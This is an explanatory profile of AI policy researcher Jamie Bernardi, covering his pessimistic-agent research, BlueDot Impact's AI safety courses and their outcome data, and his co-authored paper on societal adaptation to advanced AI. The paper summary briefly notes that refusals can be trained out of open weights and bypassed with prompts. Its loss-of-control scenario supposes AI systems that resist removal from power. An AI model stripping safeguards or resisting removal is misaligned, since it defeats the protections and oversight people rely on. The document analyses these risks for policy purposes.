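# Jamie Bernardi on AI safety education and societal adaptation to advanced AI

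## From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact and AI policy

Jamie Bernardi is an AI policy researcher who trained as a physicist and worked as a machine learning engineer. People in AI safety know him mainly for co-founding BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches people about the risks of advanced AI, and for his later policy work. He co-founded BlueDot in August 2022 and helped run early rounds of its free online course, AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF). After he moved into policy, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argued that society must prepare for AI capabilities to spread as well as try to control them. He shares first authorship with Gabriel Mukobi of Stanford University and Hilary Greaves of Oxford, and the three are listed in random order.

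AI safety is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it. The harms include criminals misusing a capable system, systems pursuing goals their makers never intended, and people losing control of AI altogether. Some researchers work on the systems themselves. Much of that work is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. Other researchers work on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company practices that surround the technology.

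Field-builders bring people, shared knowledge and institutions into a young research area instead of doing the research themselves. *Building the field of AI safety*, a piece of career advice, gives as examples co-writing a curriculum and teaching it online, matching newcomers with mentors, managing researchers and planning events. The usual argument for this work concerns hiring. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants but only a small fraction have what the employer needs, so helping one able person enter the field can make a big difference.

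### Physics, sound recognition and a pessimistic agent

Bernardi studied natural sciences at St John's College, Cambridge, from 2015 to 2019, graduating with a master's degree in physics. In *Jamie Bernardi* (2023), an article for his college's magazine, he traces his interest in AI to those years, when he and his friends liked to discuss emerging problems that few people were working on. After graduating, he spent two years as a machine learning engineer at Audio Analytic, a Cambridge start-up, writing algorithms that could pick out sounds like breaking glass or a barking dog, for uses such as home security.

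During the pandemic he began working part-time on "pessimistic" reinforcement learning with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at the University of Oxford. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high numerical reward. Bernardi's collaborator Michael Cohen, a doctoral student, had worked out the theory of a more cautious kind of agent.

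*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) starts from the problem that nobody can list every bad outcome in a complex environment, so nobody can simply program an agent to avoid them all. Cohen's agent uses a set of world-models, each a different hypothesis about how the world behaves. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of these models, then follows the policy for which that figure is highest. In symbols, it picks the policy π that maximises the minimum of V(π, ν) over all models ν in the set M, where V is expected reward. A single parameter controls how pessimistic the agent is by changing the size of M, because the worst case gets worse as more models are included.

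An agent like this will rarely try anything new, since an untested action tends to look terrible under at least one model. It can therefore hand the decision at any step to a mentor, who may be human. Cohen proved that, given an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing "unprecedented events" with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, even if its designers cannot specify the events they are worried about. Cohen also proved that the agent's performance comes to equal or exceed the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

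These are theorems about an idealised agent. Cohen wanted working demonstrations, so he needed someone who could build machine learning systems. In the summer of 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, gave Bernardi $28,320 for eight months on the project. He took over from another engineer who had stopped. *July 2021*, the fund's report on that round of grants by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists him as James Bernardi. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who wrote the entry, noted his solid engineering background and said the project had "a reasonable chance" of working out.

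Bernardi left Audio Analytic to do the research full-time and planned to go on to a PhD in safe AI, but never did. In his Effective Altruism Forum profile while he was at BlueDot, he described this period as "a brief research stint on pessimistic agents".

### The reading group and Ngo's curriculum

The research was interrupted by a course that began as an attempt to fix a struggling discussion group. In 2020 the only regular AI safety event in Cambridge was a meeting to discuss a paper or blog post. Bernardi ran a casual reading group of this kind, on technical papers. Many people wanted to join, but attendance stayed low. Newcomers would turn up, fail to follow the discussion and not come back, and they were never sure whether they needed to know machine learning first. The experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas to them.

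Dewi Erwan, who later co-founded BlueDot Impact with Bernardi, took the problem to Richard Ngo in November 2020. Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, offered to put together a structured introduction to the subject. As Bernardi remembers it, they wanted little more than an onboarding course for the local group. The organisers soon began thinking about people elsewhere, who were also spending months or years on scattered blog posts, trying to work out who was doing what and why it mattered. One organiser compared the situation to a physicist telling everyone to take up quantum physics when no university teaches it.

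Ngo selected and ordered existing papers, talks and essays, and wrote very little new material. This decision probably explains why the course succeeded in getting started. An earlier project called RAISE had tried to produce its own teaching material on AI safety and had failed. When its founder compared the two projects in November 2021, he concluded that reusing existing material had made the Cambridge course far easier to produce, and said he was "honestly perplexed" that nobody around him had thought of it. Ngo explained that he had no time to write much, and that he had borrowed the format from seminar programmes already run by university groups in effective altruism (a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources). He had also asked himself what would have helped him most when he was starting out.

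### The 2021 rounds

The pilot ran from January to March 2021. Ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world signed up. Ngo led one cohort of five for seven weeks, and Hubinger, who assessed Bernardi's grant a few months later, led the other. A cohort, here and in every later round, is a small group that meets weekly with a facilitator to discuss set readings. The pilot tested the curriculum and trained the ten leaders to facilitate cohorts themselves.

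Ngo then revised the readings heavily, and in late May Erwan's team at EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, opened applications to anyone online. One of the organisers had expected about 50 applications. The organisers' report gives the total as 268 in one place and 258 in another, and Bernardi later recalled 230. Lockdowns may have helped, since many people were looking for something to do online. The team accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, most of them outside the United Kingdom.

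The organisers ranked everyone by their knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, then grouped people of similar background to avoid the problem the reading group had. Facilitators could take a one-hour workshop to practise handling awkward discussions. In mid-July Ngo gave an introductory talk on machine learning for those who needed it. For the next seven weeks, each cohort of about five read for roughly two hours a week and met by video for an hour and a half to discuss the readings. Some cohorts replaced the last three weeks with a short set of readings on governance. The team also held five talks by researchers and two social events, and randomly paired willing participants for one-to-one conversations.

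After the seventh discussion came an optional project: around ten hours of work, spread over four weeks, on a subject of the participant's choosing.

The version of the curriculum that Ngo published in late 2021, for the next round, shows what people were reading. The first half covered the reasons for concern, starting with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's, and then how such a system might acquire the wrong goals. Participants learned to distinguish two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying a reward that captures what the designers want. Inner alignment is a separate problem because a system trained on a good reward may still end up pursuing something else. The second half covered proposed solutions, including training on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, and interpretability,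 the attempt to understand what goes on inside a neural network. The final week was about governance.

The readings changed when people complained. A participant from the pilot pointed out that the new second week assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals, which the earlier readings had taught him to question. Ngo agreed and replaced one of the readings.

### Who designed the course

Bernardi says he started working on the course in 2021. Erwan needed someone to take charge of AI safety teaching, and Bernardi, who had spent four years finding his own way to the front of the field, thought newcomers needed a faster route. But Erwan ran the programme that year, and the organisers first name Bernardi as a joint organiser for the 2022 round. Applications for that round closed in December 2021, so his work in 2021 may have been largely preparation for it.

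The 2022 round still belonged to the Cambridge group. *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals*, a call for facilitators at £800 each, gives Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC as the organiser. It was about twice the size of the previous summer's. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which Erwan wrote, records 450 applications and 342 offers of a place, at a cost of roughly £440 a student. Erwan is explicit about credit: Ngo designed the curriculum, and Erwan and Bernardi ran the course. (He calls this the second iteration. The organisers had advertised it as the third round, so he is presumably leaving out the pilot.)

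Ngo compiled the original AISF curriculum and was still maintaining it as of the last version before 2023. Later biographies of Bernardi are less clear about this. The one from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that has published his work, credits him with having "designed and ran" AISF, which is wrong about the original curriculum.

Bernardi's contribution in 2022 was largely operational. That August, writing as Jamie B (2022) in *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, he advertised for someone to automate the manual work behind the seminars so that they could run more often and take more people. The whole programme ran on an Airtable database, some automations that connected it to Slack and Google Calendar, and one Python script. An engineer who had helped the team build this system was leaving.

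Bernardi became involved in the content later. By the autumn of 2023 he described his main responsibility at BlueDot as working with experts to keep its AI safety strategy and course material up to date, with advice from researchers at OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere. Pour (2023), introducing a podcast interview with him, wrote that BlueDot made its courses in collaboration with people such as Ngo, by then at OpenAI, and David Krueger of Cambridge. So "designed" is a fair description of Bernardi's share in updating the later versions, but "ran" is safer for the course as a whole.

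### BlueDot Impact

Bernardi had hoped to continue his research alongside the teaching, but demand for the courses grew too quickly. In August 2022 he, Erwan and Will Saunter, another St John's graduate, founded BlueDot Impact with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. Besides AI, the team was already teaching a course on alternative proteins, and after the 2021 rounds it had considered others on climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security.

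The first AI safety round under the new name ran from February to April 2023. Its format had barely changed, with eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project. That summer the team renamed the course from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals.

By then the audience had changed more than the course had. Bernardi says he had expected AI safety to remain a niche subject well into the 2020s, until ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In 2023, as the British government prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, BlueDot was teaching the UK policymakers responsible for drafting AI regulation. The organisation has since grown well beyond its founders' original plans. On the page for *Technical AI Safety*, one of its current courses, BlueDot Impact reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022.

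### Into policy research

Early in 2024 Bernardi took up a Winter Fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began inside the University of Oxford. By coincidence, the round of grants that paid for his work on pessimistic agents in 2021 also included $177,000 to set GovAI up as an independent nonprofit. Part of the money GovAI applied for was to pay the salary of Markus Anderljung, who became the senior author of the adaptation paper that Bernardi co-wrote during his fellowship.

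Bernardi then took a second fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. According to his IAPS profile, *Jamie Bernardi*, he usually focuses on AI policy in the UK. He planned to spend the fellowship looking for practical proposals that governments could use to help society adapt to advanced AI, and asking what British and American policymakers could learn from each other. The ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists him as a mentor and a research fellow at IAPS.

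By the time of his undated interview with The Human Podcast, *A Safe Future Requires AI Governance & Education*, he had completed both fellowships and was BlueDot's "former AI Safety Lead". In a biography that is also undated, the Ada Lovelace Institute calls him an independent AI policy researcher who studies how society can adapt to AI. The last position that can be dated is the one at IAPS in 2024.

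## How courses build a research field: Bernardi's account and the evidence

When Bernardi started at BlueDot, he looked for accounts of whether education was worth the effort in a young field and found very few. He wrote his own after moving into policy research, and published it on 25 March 2024 as *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (again as Jamie B, 2024). The essay was partly an advertisement, since he was considering designing courses for other fields and invited readers to hire him.

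### What a course does for a young field

Bernardi thinks a field forms when people work on a problem from roughly the same framework, and that a curriculum is an excellent way to give them one. Whoever writes the curriculum has to decide what the field's problems are and how they fit together. Newcomers can then absorb that picture in weeks, though they don't have to accept it. Bernardi thinks full agreement on a curriculum is impossible, and he counts an attack on it as a success because the critic is now engaging with the field's ideas.

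Bernardi learned from the struggling reading group in Cambridge to choose an audience. "A space for everyone is a space for no-one," he writes, and he is comfortable turning people away if they have somewhere else to go. He suggests calling a beginners' event introductory, or publishing an entry requirement that people can check for themselves, such as being able to code a neural network.

Bernardi attributes much of the value of designing a course to selecting the best existing material. The first version can be wrong, as long as the designers collect feedback and keep talking to people who work in the field. Selecting material also exposes gaps. His team often found that nobody had written a paper explaining an idea they wanted to teach.

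A course also needs people who want to take it. Bernardi uses "interest overhang" to mean that more people want to learn about a field than existing courses can teach. Effective altruists had spent years telling people that AI safety mattered while offering them little to do about it, so demand already existed in 2021. In other fields, he would test for demand with an online talk, a sign-up form or some interviews before writing a course. If organisers build a course too early, it may attract nobody, and the field may have changed by the time people want to take it.

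He would look for a few other signs that a field is ready: people with useful skills have no good place to learn, the basic ideas are settled enough to explain in 30 to 60 minutes, and the people who can explain them spend too much of their time doing so for one newcomer after another.

His advice on course design is mostly ordinary good teaching practice. Each class should have a stated objective, and participants should know how each reading serves it. He recommends deciding how hard the work should be with Bloom's taxonomy, a standard ranking of learning tasks from remembering facts up to judging and creating. Participants should practise the skills they are meant to acquire and get feedback, ideally from an expert.

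Bernardi expects that if organisers only put a reading list online, few people will find it and fewer will finish it. Studying in a group makes it normal to keep going, and members recommend the course to their friends. They also meet people they can work with later, which matters in a field with few established jobs.

Bernardi says an undergraduate who starts AISF without the necessary skills will still lack them at the end, though the course may show which ones to acquire. The course took about 40 hours, spread over eight weeks, while learning machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time study. He also says courses don't create much interest, since most participants had already read a book or a few blog posts on AI safety before applying. If hardly anyone has heard of a problem, he recommends starting with advocacy.

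### Objections to the course

Some people already working in AI safety doubted that the field needed a course. They had taught themselves from the source material and suspected that anyone serious could do the same. Bernardi finds it plausible that people willing to do this were likely to become good researchers, and he accepts that the field once had few places for large numbers of graduates to go next. But even very able people take a long time to build a curriculum for a subject they don't yet know, and they have plenty of other things to do. They may also miss the most important papers, and a growing field eventually needs more people than the few who will search through forums.

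He adds that people who can see what a field contains feel freer to criticise or contribute to it. One participant in the 2021 course similarly said that it had given them the confidence to start writing, when they would otherwise have followed every link for fear of missing an argument against their work.

Other critics feared that the course would advertise AGI and inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought this worry was reasonable, but replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT everyone had heard of AGI anyway. The point about ChatGPT doesn't apply to the 2021 and early 2022 rounds, which came before its release. What people write on an application form is also weak evidence about the job they will hold three years later.

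Neither Bernardi nor Erwan says how many former participants now work on making AI more capable. BlueDot Impact's *About us* page lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the employers of its alumni, both of which build frontier models and do safety research. Bernardi admits that his answers did not satisfy everyone, but he went ahead because he judged that making the field accessible was worth the risk.

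According to Bernardi, the usual advice to a newcomer in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical posts, or to talk to researchers. A reader disputed this in a comment, pointing out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had all published reading guides since at least 2017. The reader had used one and found it very useful, but another commenter had never heard of two of the three.

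Bernardi overstated how little material existed, but his argument mostly holds. The commenter thought AISF was a great resource and guessed that the guides had not been well known. But the commenter had seen the same problem with AISF, since most of the people they gave career advice to didn't know that anyone could read its curriculum for free. The field already had reading lists, and the course added weekly meetings with other people who had done the reading and enough publicity for people to hear about it.

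### What participants reported in 2021

Bernardi's largest claim for the course is that it was the gateway into alignment for thousands of technical people. Enrolment alone is too low to support this. The Cambridge group accepted 168 participants in the summer of 2021, and BlueDot Impact gives totals of 400 for 2022 and 900 for 2023, the year it expanded into governance and biosecurity. These add up to fewer than 1,500 people by the start of 2024, and not all of them were studying alignment. He may have been including people who read the curriculum on their own, but nobody knows how many did.

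Bernardi's completion rates are also uncertain. The essay gives AISF's rate as "closer to 80%" in one place and BlueDot's average as about 75% in another, compared with around 20% for large open online courses. When a commenter asked what counted as completion, Bernardi said he meant attending all eight discussions and had quoted the figure from memory without checking it.

The organisers' records for summer 2021 provide a partial check. About 120 of the 168 participants, or 71%, attended at least three quarters of the discussions. The share who attended all of them can't have been higher and was probably much lower. Still, 71% is respectable for a free online course with no qualification at the end. Comparing it with open courses makes it look better than it is, because anyone can enrol in those, whereas the organisers chose their participants from more than 250 applicants. Despite this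 selection, a few cohorts lost all their participants.

Only 83 people, about half of the participants, had filled in the feedback form by mid-November. On average they put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5% before the course and 68% after it. They gave both numbers at the end, which the organisers thought more accurate than using the application forms, since applicants have a reason to sound committed. That is fair, but people who have just enjoyed a course may also underestimate how committed they were beforehand. People who dropped out were presumably less likely to fill in the form.

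Other answers on the form were just as encouraging and have the same weakness. Most respondents said the course was two to ten times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. About 42% had become more worried about risks from AI, 5% had become less worried and 49% had not changed their minds. One participant, who had considered working in AI safety on and off for five years, now felt much more certain that it was the wrong career. A count of people entering the field would not include that result, though the course may have helped the participant avoid a serious mistake.

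The survey is more useful as evidence about teaching. Participants gave the exercises 5.7 out of 10, the lowest score for any part of the programme. Many had skipped them because facilitators never brought them up in the discussions. This fits Bernardi's warning that people taking a course online will skip anything that looks optional. The discussions scored 7.8 and the readings 7.5, too close to say that either mattered more.

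### The 2022 outcome study

Bernardi's fourth lesson is that the impact of education is hard to measure. The effects may appear years later, and people take a course because the subject already interests them, so nobody can observe what they would have done without the course. He recommends setting a specific aim and measuring results against it. Later in 2024, Erwan tried this for the 2022 alignment course by measuring entry into full-time AI safety work.

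Erwan's team began with the 342 people who had been offered places. From their application forms, CVs and stated career plans, it judged that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. It then searched for each person online and sent out a survey in January 2024. BlueDot Impact reported that 123 were now working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105. (It gives this as 37% of the 342, but the correct figure is 36%.)

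Erwan credited the course with bringing only some of the 105 into the field. Eighty-five had already said on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety, and he argued that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. He compared those plans with what the 20 went on to do, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

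At £440 a student, 342 places cost about £150,000. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 new entrants, assuming none of them would have become entrants without the course. Dividing the total by the 20 instead gives about £7,500 each. However, Erwan credits the course with "most of the 20" in the main text and with all of them in the conclusion. If "most" meant only 11, the cost would be nearly £13,700 each.

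All of these figures depend on Erwan's guess about what people would have done otherwise, because the study had no control group. He could have formed a rough one from the 108 applications, out of 450, that did not lead to a place. Looking up those applicants in the same way, especially the ones who only just missed out, would have shown how many people with similar ambitions entered the field anyway. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the organisers had presumably rejected the weaker candidates and anyone could read the curriculum online. But it would have been much better than no comparison, particularly as ChatGPT was released between the course and the survey and drew many people towards AI safety who had never taken a course in it.

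The division into 85 and 20 is also uncertain. People who apply for a course on AI alignment have some interest in the subject, whatever career plans they report, so a few of the 20 might have entered the field without it. Many people with tentative plans never act on them, so some of the 85 may have needed the course. Erwan doesn't estimate how much sooner the 85 found work. If each of them started six months earlier because of the course, it added about 42 years of work to the field, compared with about seven years if they started one month earlier.

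Erwan had an interest in the result, because he had run the course and was leading the organisation whose work he was assessing. That doesn't make the study dishonest, and he was restrained in claiming 20 people when he could have claimed 105. But the method relied on his judgment of what counted as AI safety work and whose plans had really changed. Grateful alumni were probably also more willing to return the survey.

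Other errors may have led to an undercount, since an online search will miss people whose work leaves no public trace. The team also didn't reliably know who had attended in 2022, so the 342 may include people who never turned up. The evidence shows that many people who took the course went on to work in the field, but not whether the course changed a handful of careers or several dozen.

### BlueDot since Bernardi left

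BlueDot Impact's funding and student numbers have both grown quickly. By November 2026, BlueDot had raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants. It moved its headquarters to San Francisco that year and plans to expand from 20 staff to 50 within 12 months. Part of the earlier money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* records a two-year grant of $2,468,511, dated August 2024.

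BlueDot Impact has taken Bernardi's advice about choosing an audience further than he did. In 2022 it offered places to about three quarters of applicants. By April 2026 it was rejecting more than half of the applicants to its AGI Strategy course and about 75% of those to Frontier AI Governance. BlueDot thinks many of the governance applicants had chosen the wrong course. It now states what it doesn't teach, such as corporate compliance or bias in hiring software, and sends beginners to a short introductory course.

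It also looks for people who are already doing something about AI safety, such as applying for jobs, writing or building things. It asks prospective applicants to consider whether they will act on the course "fully within six months". BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing. A course that admits people who are about to act will probably have many graduates who act, even if the course itself does very little. BlueDot has followed Bernardi in choosing something specific to count, but its figure includes no estimate of what would have happened without the course, whereas the 2022 study included an attempt at one.

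Success can be hard to measure even when a program has a specific aim. The first version of the incubator aimed to find at least one pair of co-founders ready to start something. Seven participants spent five days developing project ideas, but when BlueDot Impact wrote about the incubator the following week, it still didn't know whether it had met that goal.

Bernardi's point that 40 hours can't teach fundamental skills seems to have had more influence, though BlueDot Impact may have reached the same conclusion independently. BlueDot's *Programs* advertises an AI security bootcamp and an eight-week, full-time fellowship in San Francisco that starts in February 2027 and covers flights, housing and food. Its *Context Week* describes a four-day trial in Berkeley in which 24 people read primary sources, debated assigned positions and drafted career memos. Assigning positions is a sensible way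 to keep people who learn the same framework from all adopting the same opinions.

BlueDot also pays people to take the next step, which the Cambridge organisers could only encourage. Its career transition grants range from $20,000 to $200,000. The most pessimistic cost figure for 2022, £13,700 for each person who would not otherwise have entered the field, is less than the smallest of these grants at 2024 exchange rates. This comparison is a reason to want better evidence about the courses before concluding that the field no longer needs them.

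BlueDot Impact's clearest departure from Bernardi's essay is in how it treats demand. He advised organisers to find and serve existing interest. When it had five staff, BlueDot wrote that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and that the world needed 100,000 by 2030. In an October 2026 podcast from BlueDot, Erwan put the current number at two to three thousand. There are too few keen forum readers to close that gap, so BlueDot now recruits and funds people and helps them start organisations. BlueDot's *About this blog* describes the strategy as finding "capable owners" for the most important problems, and advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs.

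BlueDot Impact has changed its curriculum along with its strategy. In 2025 it interviewed more than 50 experts and decided that its courses were too narrow. It then planned new courses around "defence in depth", the principle in nuclear and aviation safety that several independent safeguards should keep a fault from becoming a disaster. BlueDot's version has five layers: prevent dangerous AI systems from being trained, detect what systems can do, constrain them, withstand the harm they cause, and adapt to the society that results.

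Ngo's original readings dealt mostly with aligning AI systems. Withstanding and adapting to AI are much closer to the subject Bernardi had taken up in 2024. BlueDot planned a course in "defensive engineering" for people who would build resilient infrastructure, but in November 2026 the closest of the four main courses open to applicants was biosecurity.

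## The argument and framework of "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI"

Bernardi wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* with Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves, Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim of GovAI. All but Heim are marked as equal contributors. The five authors released the paper in May 2024 and revised it in January 2025.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the ways of reducing AI risk into capability-modifying interventions and adaptation. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI capabilities exist or who can get them, for example by training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or by regulating its release. Adaptation takes the capabilities and their spread as given and changes something else in society to reduce the resulting harm.

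The distinction comes from climate policy, where governments cut emissions to limit warming and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues have no such figure for AI, but their impression is that responses to more modest AI systems already consist largely of adaptation, while responses to advanced systems mostly focus on controlling them.

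An appendix to "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" acknowledges that Sayash Kapoor and others, writing about open models earlier in 2024, had used "defence" to mean much the same thing as "adaptation". Kapoor's group considered only deliberate misuse, while Bernardi's paper also covers accidents and loss of control.

### Why controls on AI will not be enough

Training a model to a fixed standard keeps getting cheaper, so more people can do it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to better chips and better algorithms. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed to reach one standard in image recognition halved every nine months because of better algorithms. Together, these rates imply that the cost of meeting the standard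 falls about 160-fold in four years. The actual cost fell slightly faster, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

For language models, Bernardi and colleagues cite GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By May 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, according to data from the research group Epoch AI. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) used a somewhat lower threshold and found 81 models, 42 of them published in 2023. Anyone could download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of 38 of the 81.

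This evidence is more than two years old, but the trend has continued. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the most capable open-weight models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026.

A government that regulates every model above a fixed level of capability will have to oversee more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think this would be impractical and undesirable. They accept that rules covering only the leading models, with a threshold that rises over time, may remain workable. But a dangerous model remains dangerous after a better one is built, so these rules would leave more and more dangerous models to be dealt with in some other way.

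Cheaper training also helps the leading companies. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent, f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. As both functions improve over time, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given sum buys better performance (the performance effect). The largest spenders should therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and everyone else will get it later. Society has the time in between to prepare, and defenders can use better AI than most attackers have.

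The case for adaptation also depends on the weakness of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests or filtering what users type. Some developers leave them out. The French company Mistral released some models without them so that users could "test and refine moderation" themselves. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away, as two research teams showed in 2023, and people without the weights can often find prompts that get around them. Weights also leak online, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after the company began offering the model to researchers on request.

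Bernardi and colleagues concede that such failures had done relatively limited damage by the time they wrote, and that some safeguards, such as making a model "unlearn" a subject, are harder to undo. They worry about the same failures in more capable models. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), users could still remove the guardrails from open-weight models in August 2026.

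Safeguards that do work have a different cost, because they block useful requests along with harmful ones. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might stop a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and people trying to cure diseases. Anderljung had already studied this problem. To judge whether a restriction is worthwhile, Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, multiply two ratios:

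- the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use
- the restriction's effect on misuse divided by its effect on legitimate use

If the product is greater than 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the benefits it blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 26% of the malicious requests while wrongly blocking 9% of the others. (An OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text had this accuracy in 2023.) The filter is worth having only if the average misuse does more than about 350 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. Writing spam probably doesn't do that much harm, but helping to start a pandemic certainly would.

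Anderljung and Hazell expected measures closer to the harm to be more precise, because the people taking them know more about the situation. A model's developer often can't tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or a security consultant. Even so, they concluded that society should restrict some capabilities, especially when the potential harm is great and later measures are inadequate.

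Bernardi and colleagues are more hopeful about open-weight models, concluding that adaptation might let society keep more of their benefits. These models encourage innovation, let outsiders examine them and keep a few companies from holding all the power, but people have already used them to make sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse. Without adaptation, the main way to prevent such harm is to restrict openness.

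### How a capability leads to harm

The framework follows an AI capability through five steps, with a type of intervention just before each one. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends someone a personalised message that seems to come from a person they trust, hoping to trick them into revealing sensitive information.

| Step | Spear-phishing example | Intervention before this step |
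|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes convincing messages | Development: train it to refuse suspicious requests |
| Diffusion | A criminal gets access to the model | Diffusion: offer it only through an online service with safeguards |
| Use | The criminal sends messages to staff at an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details harder to find |
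| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the manufacturer's files | Defence: train staff to recognise phishing |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: keep some false documents among the real ones |

The last three kinds of intervention are adaptation. Avoidance can make an attack harder, as in the table, or less attractive. Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance, even though courts impose it after the crime, because the threat discourages people beforehand. For defence, the manufacturer could also install tools that flag suspicious emails, and let only a few employees open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. For remedy, a government could make it less tempting for staff with relevant expertise to work for the foreign state, since documents alone are often not enough to build a weapon. Bernardi's blog post *Resilience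 and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses the example of a financial scam instead, with insurance and compensation as the remedies.

Acting at several steps helps because the reductions in harm multiply. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average damage from each success. Avoidance reduces the first number, defence the second and remedy the third. Halving all three would cut expected harm to an eighth, even if no single measure worked very well. In practice, the numbers affect one another. Criminals whose attempts keep failing might give up, or they might use AI to make ten times as many attempts.

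People using the framework have to choose which event to call the initial harm, and Bernardi and colleagues admit that several choices can be equally valid. They suggest fixing one event and working outwards from it. For instance, someone who starts from unauthorised access to a computer system will have to consider dishonest employees, whom a study of phishing alone would miss.

### Elections, infrastructure and AI decision-makers

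Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to three more risks to help people think of options. They make no claim about how likely or important these risks are, or whether the measures they list are good ones.

In the election example, someone uses AI to produce fake recordings of politicians or false information about where to vote. The initial harm is that voters believe things they otherwise would not, and the impact is an unrepresentative result or a loss of trust in elections. Governments could make such interference a crime, and social media platforms could require proof that an account belongs to a human. Defences include labelling AI-generated content, recording where genuine photographs came from and teaching the public to be sceptical. As a last resort, a government could rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done, in whole or in part, for other reasons.

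Teaching people to spot fakes already looks like a weak defence. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, American adults correctly identified about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, when guessing would get about half right. Records of where a genuine photograph came from should remain useful for longer, because they don't rely on people telling real images from fake ones by eye.

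In the cyberterrorism example, a small group uses AI to attack a power grid or a hospital. International agreements could help avoid attacks by making the attackers easier to catch, and defenders could use AI to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and regular practice at restarting the grid. Avoidance, defence and remedy describe where a measure has its effect, but even remedies need preparation before the attack. Someone has to buy the generators years earlier, so a government that waits for the initial harm before thinking about remedies will have few available.

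Loss of control is a harder case because nobody needs to intend harm. Companies, governments and armies hand over more decisions to AI because doing so seems cheaper or better, until AI systems make many high-stakes decisions that no human can effectively oversee. Bernardi and colleagues treat that situation as the initial harm. Its impact could range from some very bad decisions to an existential catastrophe. They suggest restricting automation in important roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. Defences include audits and rules requiring a human to approve certain decisions.

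The remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from power, as competition authorities break up monopolies. This could work for an AI system running one company badly. But if society has lost control more generally, the agencies may depend on the same systems, or the systems may be able to resist removal. Nearly all the useful work on the most serious version of this risk therefore has to happen before a remedy is needed.

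### Building the capacity to adapt

Society will have to keep adapting as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle.

The first step needs information from every stage of an AI system's development and use. Reports of large training runs can show where new capabilities are likely to appear. Tests before release show what a model can do, usage data show who is relying on it, and incident reports show what has gone wrong. Bernardi and colleagues give an example of acting early: two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws became widespread.

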